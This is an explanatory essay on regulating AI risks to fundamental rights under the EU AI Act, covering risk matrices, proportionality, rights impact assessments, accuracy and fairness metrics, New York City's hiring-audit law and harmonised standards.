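Suppose the provider of the CV software considers two harms. In harm A, the software ranks good applicants too low because they have taken career breaks. In harm B, it reveals an applicant's serious illness to recruiters. The provider rates A at 4 for probability and 2 for severity, and B at 2 for probability and 5 for severity. Multiplying the two ratings gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 10, so B comes first.

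A colleague now renumbers the five steps of the severity scale from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. She keeps the steps in the same order, but raises the upper four numbers because she thinks everything above the lowest step is grave.

| Harm | Probability | Severity, first labels | Score | Severity, new labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good applicants ranked too low | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
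| B: illness revealed | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 18 |

Harm A is now well ahead, although both colleagues agree that B is more severe and A more probable.

The ranking can flip because the labels are ordinal. Like finishing places in a race, they give an order but no distances, yet multiplication treats them as quantities. A's probability label is twice B's, so B scores higher only if its severity label is more than twice A's. B's severity label is 2.5 times A's under the first numbering and 1.5 times under the new one. Nothing about a missed interview or a revealed illness makes 2.5 the correct ratio, so whoever numbered the scale decided which risk ranked higher. Renumbering can't reverse the order if one harm is worse on both scales, but in that case the ranking is clear without multiplication.

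Probability labels have the same defect, although a company with enough data could replace them with observed frequencies. A factory owner could also replace severity labels with repair costs, and multiplying probability by cost would then give a meaningful expected loss. But the severity of a rights violation has no comparable unit.

*Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and Carnegie Mellon University, warns that providers and deployers who quantify risks themselves could engage in "risk hacking", putting a system in too low a category to avoid duties. An obvious way to do this is to claim the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems without significant risk. A risk matrix can still be useful as a record, because if a provider scores the severity of a lost interview as 2, a regulator can see that judgment and dispute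 it.

### Can anyone put a number on a right?

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat and colleagues grant that quantifying risks to rights would make it easier to set limits, inspect systems and compare designs, but they raise eight objections to it. The objections concern what numbers can represent, what it means to tolerate a violation, how numbers affect the people who use them, and who has the evidence.

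Their objections about representation go beyond multiplication. They argue that nobody can express the severity of one kind of violation in terms of another, and that human dignity by its nature rules out valuing people in numbers. Rights also depend on one another, so a score for one right in isolation can miss much of its purpose. For privacy, for example, engineers can measure k-anonymity, which requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least k−1 others, and differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Both concern how well a system hides individuals. But German constitutional law also protects people's freedom to form their own identity, and to speak or act without worrying about what unknown data processing will do to them. A system could do very well on either measure and still sort people by criteria they can't understand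 or challenge. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the measures lack content validity.

The right weights also vary with the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm, whereas criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as the worse error. A single scale for all uses of AI would have to ignore these differences or favour one setting over another.

Orwat and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that a scale suggests an organisation may violate a right a little, and that accepting violations for a certain percentage of people denies those people equal moral worth. As a general objection, this is too broad. Every criminal court convicts some innocent people, and human recruiters discriminate too, so forbidding any foreseeable error would also rule out the alternatives to AI. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that the law permits limits on many rights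 under strict conditions. The objection is much stronger for rights that allow no exceptions, and where a mistake is grave and hard to undo. They give the example of software that predicts reoffending, where tolerating an error rate can mean tolerating wrongful imprisonment.

Orwat and colleagues also expect numbers to change behaviour. Figures can make a political choice look scientifically neutral, and a widely used metric may gradually change what engineers mean by fairness. Developers may concentrate on the training data they can measure and neglect how staff use the results, or never ask whether to use AI at all. The histories of accounting and auditing make this plausible. But Orwat and colleagues rely mainly on older research on quantification, and they could not have observed companies under the high-risk duties, which have yet to begin. The objection is also weaker against a company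 that publishes its scales and explains its ratings.

A more practical objection is that providers hold most of the evidence about how often their systems harm people, so outsiders can't easily repeat or challenge an estimate. Better access to data and independent testing would help, so the objection is partly an argument for more measurement.

The strongest of these objections are the lack of a common unit and the providers' control of the evidence. Without a common unit, even an honest and well-informed assessor cannot meaningfully add or multiply violations of different rights. Even where a unit exists, as with error rates, outsiders can't rely on a figure they cannot check. Despite these objections, Orwat and colleagues want scientists and the public to work out which rights can be quantified, and how, and which should not be.

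Even a perfect measure of a risk to fundamental rights would not determine how much of that risk is acceptable. In workplace safety, scientists can often find the exposure at which a chemical begins to injure people, and officials can consider that when they set a limit. Research can show what causes a model to discriminate, but it can't determine how much discrimination is tolerable.

### How a court would approach it

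Courts have long had to decide when someone may restrict a right. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction needs a basis in law, must respect the essence of the right and must be proportionate. Imagine that a welfare office uses software to select people whose benefits it will review and perhaps stop. A judge who applied the proportionality test would take four steps:

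1. **Legitimate aim.** The office wants to prevent fraud, which is a proper purpose.
2. **Suitability.** The software has to help with that purpose. If it finds no more fraud than random checks would, the office loses here.
3. **Necessity.** The office must not have a milder method that works as well, such as a model that uses less personal data.
4. **Balancing.** The fraud prevented must justify the burden on claimants, including honest people who temporarily lose their income.

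A risk matrix covers only part of this. It rates the harm to claimants but not the benefit of the software, so a useful system and a useless one can get the same score. The judge could reject the useless one at the second step, however mild the harm. The matrix also takes the use of the software for granted, a limit Kaminski finds in risk regulation generally. The third step could lead the office to choose something else.

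Some objections cannot be expressed as a score. Orwat and colleagues describe a Finnish case about automated credit decisions, in which the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited reliance on protected characteristics such as sex. It also criticised the lender's use of statistics about other people to judge an individual applicant. A more accurate model would not have answered this criticism, because the tribunal objected to how the lender had reached its decision.

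Proportionality also has weaknesses. Judges who balance fraud prevention against lost income have no common unit either, so they have to argue for their conclusion, and other judges may disagree. But they hear both sides, give reasons and usually face appeal, safeguards that a provider's internal risk meeting lacks. Courts mostly act after the harm and decide one case at a time, whereas a provider must decide before it sells a system to many different customers. Orwat and colleagues accept that rules written for judges are hard to turn into general standards for product design. They are more troubled that the AI Act in effect leaves proportionality decisions to private companies, when legislatures and the highest courts would normally make them.

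The test still needs numbers as evidence. The welfare office can't show that its software is suitable without comparing it with random checks, and the judge needs an error rate to know how many honest claimants will suffer. But the judge has to explain why these figures justify the restriction.

### Methods without a total score

Several groups have tried to give companies and public bodies a better tool than a multiplied score. Novelli and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, build a proportionality test into the assessment. They ask assessors to describe a concrete scenario, with a particular system, setting and group of people. Using an approach from climate research, assessors analyse how a hazard interacts with people's exposure and vulnerability and with the measures taken in response, and then weigh the competing values. The same CV software could therefore pose a greater risk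 at a dominant local employer than at a firm with many competitors. Using scenarios to decide a system's tier would be unpredictable, which was the Commission's reason for rejecting self-assessment in 2021. The method is easier to defend as a way of managing risks once the tier is known. The KIT and Carnegie Mellon work also goes beyond harm, covering the legitimate purposes of providers and deployers and the cost of regulation as well as rights.

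Mantelero (2026) sets out a simpler procedure in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, written at the request of the Commission's research ethics team for researchers who seek EU funding. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the document is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the assessor considers each right separately, weighing the probability of harm, its severity, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of repairing it. Each right then gets a rating of low, medium, high or very high. The assessor never turns the ratings into numbers or averages them across rights, so a good result for privacy can't cancel a bad one for equal treatment.

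This removes the arithmetic that caused the reversal in the matrix example. The assessor still has to use judgment to combine the answers about one right, for example when deciding whether a rare, devastating harm deserves the same rating as a common, mild one. Two assessors may draw the line between "high" and "very high" in different places, but they will explain their disagreement in words that a claimant or a judge can follow.

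The choice of rights also matters, because a right that an assessor leaves out gets no rating. Mantelero's examples draw on 35 articles of the Charter. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others too.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, gives the people affected a larger role in its HUDERIA method, adopted as non-binding guidance in 2024. The method covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation using the method first analyses the context to decide whether a fuller assessment is needed and how detailed it should be. It consults the people whom the system may affect, assesses the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of the harms, and plans how to prevent or repair them. Consultation can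 reveal harms that a developer would not have thought to rate. But the organisation decides whom to consult and what to do with their answers, so HUDERIA can improve input legitimacy but not guarantee it.

### Templates and trials

Banks and public authorities have begun to receive forms for assessing risks to fundamental rights. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (2025), by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, combines a questionnaire with a matrix and applies them to a use case called LoanLens. Seven of the ten researchers worked for Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. Bank staff know lending systems well, so their work is useful as a practical trial. It would be weak evidence that the method protects borrowers, because a bank has an interest in forms it can complete and pass.

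Catalonia's data protection authority presented a rights assessment model in Barcelona on 28 January 2025, according to the Politecnico di Torino. In October 2026 it released a free desktop tool. Users rate four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026). The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from the Catalan network DPD en xarxa, combines the rights assessment with the one for data protection. It includes questions about necessity, proportionality and the opinions of the people whose data the system uses, so a form can cover at least some of what a judge would ask. However, those questions are in the data protection half, and Mantelero's analysis of data protection assessments found that they pay little attention to other rights. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*,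 written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, instead starts from human-rights standards and takes public authorities through five phases.

The official form is still a draft. In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the European Commission to consult the public on the form and issue guidance. The Commission published the draft on 16 November 2026, with an explanatory notice and contributions from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. It also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the form on one of their own systems. These trials should show whether a hospital or a bank can complete it. Testing whether the form identifies harms would require comparing the answers with what later happens to patients and borrowers, and deployers don't have to start using it until 2 December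 2027. The draft follows the six parts of Article 27. Unless its detailed questions go further, a welfare office could complete the form without explaining why it needs the software.

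## Accuracy and fairness metrics: what happens when a value becomes a number

A company that suspects its hiring software discriminates has to test it to find out. The AI Act deals with testing mainly in Article 10, on data and bias, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Engineers will have to produce many numbers to comply with these articles, but neither sets a threshold.

### Duties without a figure

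Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the system's instructions. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased results become the data for later results. The European Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article sets no deadline for them. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which follows the amended Act, gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in regulated products, eight months after the date for Annex III uses.

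Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure, which is a question of construct validity. For example, a company whose hiring software learned from managers' past ratings would have to explain why it treats those ratings as a measure of ability. But Article 10 doesn't define bias, set a metric for it or specify how representative the data must be.

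The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to name, in their technical documentation, the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. They must also explain why the performance metrics suit the system, record any trade-offs, and report accuracy both overall and for specific groups. The Act therefore requires providers to justify their metrics but lets them choose which ones to use.

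Testing for bias also requires sensitive data. A provider can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. The Act has an exception, which the 2026 amendments moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lets the provider use such data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must restrict access to the data, may not share them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The amendments extended this permission to deployers and to companies whose systems are not high-risk, but did not oblige them to look for bias. The legislators thus accepted some loss of privacy so that companies could measure discrimination, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus calls bias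 detection and correction "a substantial public interest".

### What an accuracy figure contains

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with an app said to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. In statistics, accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people who use the app have melanoma. A program that told everyone they were healthy would be right 998 times in 1,000, so it would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would never find a cancer. The app may be much better than this, but its accuracy figure can't show that.

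The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly. In its request to the European standards bodies, the Commission explained that accuracy means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. A provider therefore has to decide what counts as performing the task well. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this decision into four choices, each of which involves values as well as technique.

The developer first chooses a metric. Plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as one error each, although a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm usually leads to worry and an unnecessary appointment. Recall is the share of melanomas that the app finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The developer could instead give missed melanomas more weight, but would then have to decide how many unnecessary appointments are as bad as one missed melanoma. Some people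 deny that any such number exists.

A developer who uses several metrics has to decide whether to combine them. The F1 score, a popular combination, is calculated like this:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A melanoma detector with 30% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of 0.45, and so does one with 90% precision and 30% recall. A hospital that saw only the F1 score could not tell whether the software it was buying finds nine in ten melanomas or three in ten. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues prefer to report the metrics separately, though the developer then has to decide what level of each is good enough.

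Measured accuracy also depends on the test data. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so developers try to include the right proportions of people by sex, age and ethnicity. Getting every combination right takes a very large dataset, and one with the right shares of women and Black patients may still contain very few Black women. If it contains only 20 melanomas from one group and the app finds 18, the measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Developers can also make an app look better than it is by putting different photographs of the same patient in the training and test data, because the test then no longer measures how the app performs on new patients.

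Finally, someone must decide what score is good enough to put the app into use. The developer could compare the app with dermatologists, but would have to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. The required score also depends on the app's role. If a hospital uses it to replace dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologists, but a lower score may be enough if it only supplements visits to a family doctor.

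Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work under the AI Act and that developers should record the reasons for their choices. Their conclusion about thresholds is convincing for the Act as a whole, which covers exam grading and border control as well as medicine, but less so for a single use. A regulator could require a minimum recall for melanoma apps that replace a dermatologist, for example, though whether technical standards should set such minimums is a separate dispute. Documentation alone also leaves developers' choices in place unless an authority has the expertise to challenge them.

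### Robust to what?

A robust system is roughly one that keeps working well when its inputs change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that this definition means little until a provider specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may care about recall and tolerate false alerts. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some harmless videos.

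Two studies of software that detects disease in medical images used the same measure of performance to test for different problems. Researchers working on kidney cancer tested their system against sabotage, using six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, in which someone deliberately alters an image to mislead the software. Researchers working on tuberculosis tested the effect of a change of population. They trained their system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States as well. Both teams used the same broad type of neural network and measured the probability that the system gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one.

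Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' settings, since manipulation is a plausible danger in digital pathology. That is probably only part of the explanation, because pathology laboratories also receive slides from unfamiliar hospitals, and researchers often test what interests them. Under Article 15 as it stands, a provider could choose the test that its system is more likely to pass and truthfully report the result as evidence of robustness. Tamponi and colleagues want standards for each field that list the relevant disturbances, and a shared collection of tests that providers could add to.

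### Equal in which respect?

Fairness metrics can conflict even when everyone agrees on the data and the arithmetic. For example, a classifier might screen two groups of 1,000 people each for some characteristic, such as a disease or the right qualifications for a job. In group A, 500 people have it, and in group B, 200 do. In each group, the classifier flags 80% of the people who have the characteristic, and 80% of the people it flags have it.

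| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the characteristic whom the classifier wrongly flags. It is four times as high in group A as in the other group, although the classifier scores equally well for both groups on the other two measures.

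An identity explains why. Let p be the share of true cases in a group, TPR the true positive rate (the share of true cases the classifier finds) and PPV the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are true cases). TPR is another name for recall, and PPV for precision. The false positive rate, FPR, is then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The true cases that the classifier finds make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them, the classifier wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV other people, or one for every four true cases found when PPV is 80%. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by the share who are not true cases, 1 − p, gives the identity. The false positive rate is therefore 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B.

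If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a classifier that never flags anyone wrongly and one that finds no true cases. A more accurate classifier would still reduce the harm. With a PPV of 99%, the false positive rates would be about 0.8% and 0.2%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

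The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for rating defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its ratings in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white had a new arrest.

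Both sides had the numbers right. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had a new arrest, so similar predictive values for the two groups led to a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. COMPAS also identified 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, against 52% of the white ones, which widened the gap.

Chouldechova's result doesn't settle which measure a court should equalise. A judge who sees a high rating may want to know how often such ratings are correct, which is the PPV. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The identity also takes p as given, and in COMPAS p is the rate of new arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in p between the groups comes from policing, and predictive values that are equal for arrests could be unequal for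 crimes.

Equalising the false positive rates would make the classifier less accurate for one of the groups. To reduce group A's rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the classifier could find only 100 of the group's 500 true cases instead of 400. Raising group B's rate to 20% while still finding 80% of its cases would mean wrongly flagging 160 people instead of 40, and half of all the flags in group B would then be wrong. Those 120 extra mistakes may be acceptable if a flag leads to a free medical check, but they are not acceptable if it leads to jail.

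Articles 10 and 15 leave this choice to the provider. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, see the lack of fairness metrics as a serious gap, because companies can't tell what the law expects and may face liability. They propose a public dashboard on which vendors would show several measures:

- demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group;
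- equal opportunity, which requires the same TPR in each group;
- equalised odds, which normally requires both the same TPR and the same FPR.

The classifier in the example passes on equal opportunity but fails on demographic parity, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. It also fails on equalised odds. But Teodorescu and colleagues define equalised odds by the true positive rate and the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the classifier misses. These two rates always add up to 100%, so if one is equal across the groups, the other must be too, and the classifier passes by this definition. This is a small slip in a research article, but in a regulation it could decide whether a company may sell its product.

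### One number for several groups

Buyers and regulators who compare many groups often want a single number. Suppose a face recognition system has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 6% in five groups of equal size, while a rival has a rate of 2% in every group. Both have an average error rate of 2%. Dividing the highest group rate by the lowest gives 6 for the uneven system and 1 for its rival. If the group with the 6% rate made up only 2% of the population, the uneven system's overall error rate would be 1.1%, which would make it look better than its rival.

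NIST has faced this problem in its tests of face recognition. For a 2019 report on demographic effects, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. Many algorithms made false matches, taking two different people for the same person, between 10 and 100 times as often in some demographic groups as in others, and sometimes the gap was larger. False match rates were often high for East Asian faces, but several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on them, which suggests that developers can reduce such gaps, perhaps with different training data.

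In a 2022 report, Grother compared ways to summarise the differences. One divides the worst rate by the best, which gives 6 for the uneven system above. Another divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, an average found by multiplying the rates together and taking a root, which gives about 4.2. Neither figure is more correct, but the first depends heavily on the best group's rate, which may be so low that a few errors change it.

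A ratio also doesn't show how common errors are. Rates of 0.01% and 0.06% give the same ratio of 6 as rates of 1% and 6%. A developer could even get a perfect score of 1 by making the system worse for everyone, with errors of 6% in all five groups. A buyer therefore needs the separate rates, which NIST also publishes, and needs to know what an error can lead to. A false match may let a stranger unlock someone's phone, or lead police who are searching a database of faces to arrest the wrong person.

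### New York City names a metric

New York City went further than the EU by choosing a metric for its rules on hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Before an employer uses such a tool, it must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias. It must also repeat the audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its slides for auditors, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), give 5 July 2023 as the date its rules took effect.

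The rules require auditors to calculate an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. New York's Local Law 144 uses the same formula but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with the law as long as it publishes the figure and meets the other duties, though it may still be breaking discrimination law.

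Suppose an employer uses the classifier from the earlier example to draw up a shortlist, and the true cases are qualified applicants. It selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.40, half the 0.8 in the rule of thumb. The employer could answer that the tool finds qualified applicants equally well in both groups. To reach 0.8 without shortening group A's list, it would have to select 400 people from group B, of whom at most 200 are qualified. But an applicant from group B could ask how the employer defined "qualified". If it meant people like those past managers promoted, and those managers favoured group A, the difference in qualifications may itself reflect discrimination. The impact ratio gives people a reason to investigate the disparity, but it can't show whether the employer or the applicant is right.

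When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above it, so the impact ratio is 1. If recruiters interview only the top 50 applicants, and 45 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues criticise many of the audits for using metrics that don't match how employers use the tools.

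The law's audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that industry lobbying influenced which tools the law covers and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

### What employers and inspectors did

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They had up to 30 minutes for each employer, and the researchers then checked their findings. Only 18 employers had published an audit report and 13 a notice; 11 of them had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

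These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Applicants and researchers can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

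The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Nearly all the tools may have treated the groups similarly, or employers may have withheld the bad results. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. For unknown reasons, one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding results, but the law gives them a reason to. Fines for violating it reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a low published ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

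The audits themselves also have gaps. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous people. The exclusion is statistically sensible, but it leaves out some of the people most exposed to discrimination.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Many applicants had not given their sex or race, and the researchers show that these missing answers could often bring a ratio below 0.8. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.9. But if another 50 applicants left the question blank, and five of them advanced, the true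 ratio would be 0.67 if all 50 were women. This is the extreme case, but readers of the audit can't rule it out. The EU's Article 4a permits companies to use such data but doesn't require applicants to provide them.

The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

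The 17 breaches were only potential ones, but two public bodies had still applied the same law to the same companies and reached very different results. A fixed metric appeals partly because different officials should get the same answer with it. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

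### What disclosure makes possible

A metric can be worth naming even if it is imperfect. ProPublica and Northpointe could argue about COMPAS because its ratings were available to compare with later arrests, and Chouldechova could then show exactly why they disagreed. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much missing data matters because the law had made employers publish their figures.

Wright and colleagues see some value in Local Law 144 for similar reasons. They think it is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure results and discuss whether they need these tools. One company told the researchers it no longer used the tools for jobs in New York City. It is unknown whether this reduced discrimination, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software and no law requires employers to publish their recruiters' impact ratios. Wright and colleagues would like employers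 to report those ratios too, so that applicants can compare human recruiters with the software.

They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, while accepting that any minimum would be "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". Unlike publication alone, a minimum would pressure employers to change tools with low ratios, but it would also penalise the classifier with the ratio of 0.40 whether the gap came from biased software, a biased definition of "qualified" or a real difference in training. A minimum would probably work best as the four-fifths rule does in federal practice, where a low ratio starts an investigation and the employer can then defend its method.

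Wright and colleagues' other proposals are easier to accept. They want a common place and format for audits, and they want the law to cover tools according to their purpose, whatever weight an employer claims to give them. The AI Act mostly does cover tools by purpose, so the same CV-ranking software is high-risk whichever employer buys it. The exemption in Article 6(3), for systems that don't materially influence decisions, leaves a smaller version of the gap that Wright and colleagues want to close.

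New York's law requires more public disclosure than the EU AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires a provider to declare its system's accuracy to the organisations that use it, and Annex IV requires detailed results for particular groups in the technical documentation the provider prepares for the authorities. Neither requires an employer to publish how its applicants fared. A rejected applicant in Europe who wanted to challenge a hiring tool as ProPublica challenged COMPAS would first have to obtain the figures.

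## Harmonised standards: private bodies write the technical detail of a rights law

Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the AI Act leave providers to choose their metrics and decide how much risk is acceptable. In EU product law, companies usually find such details in harmonised standards, technical documents that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The EU has relied on these since 1985. As Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act is the first attempt to protect fundamental rights through such standards.

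### From a legal requirement to a CE mark

Under this system, legislators write "essential requirements", which state what a product must achieve, and leave the technical means to standards. Article 15's "appropriate level of accuracy" is one such requirement. The Commission then asks a standards body to write the detail. It issued its first request on AI, M/593, in 2023, before legislators adopted the Act, and replaced it with a revised one, M/613, in 2025. The 2023 request covered ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

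Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. They had set up a committee for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Experts from the national bodies write the drafts. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), a white paper that defends the system, explains that drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law. The draft then goes out for public comment, called the enquiry, and normally to a vote of the national bodies.

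Once CEN and CENELEC have finished a standard, the European Commission checks whether it fits the Act. For other products, the Commission can use outside consultants. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its own staff would assess the AI standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials did a trial assessment of all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

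If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. If the company that sells CV-ranking software follows a referenced standard on datasets, an authority that doubts its data has to show what is wrong with them. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove by its own methods that it complies. Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but Advocate General Laila Medina concluded in a 2023 opinion for the EU's Court of Justice that manufacturers have no realistic alternative.

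The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does this itself. A provider of biometric systems may also do so if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, a usually private outside organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure in that product's own law. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No public authority has to approve the system first. The maker of the CV software can therefore choose its metrics, judge its residual risk, check its own work and apply the mark.

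### Who sits on the committee

Anyone can apply to join a national standards body, and members can ask to work on European drafts. Employers usually pay the membership fee, and drafting takes years, so the process favours organisations that can spare staff.

Nobody has published an official count of JTC 21's members by employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. It later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied with results from a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

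These figures support opposite conclusions, but they may not measure the same thing. The questionnaire covered the working groups, where the drafting happens, and people who answer a survey about diversity may differ from those who don't. A self-employed consultant could count as a business interest in one tally and as an independent in the other. Neither outsiders nor the Commission can settle the matter, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that sent each expert but not the expert's employer. Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence, because one full-time specialist can shape a text more than five people who attend when they can.

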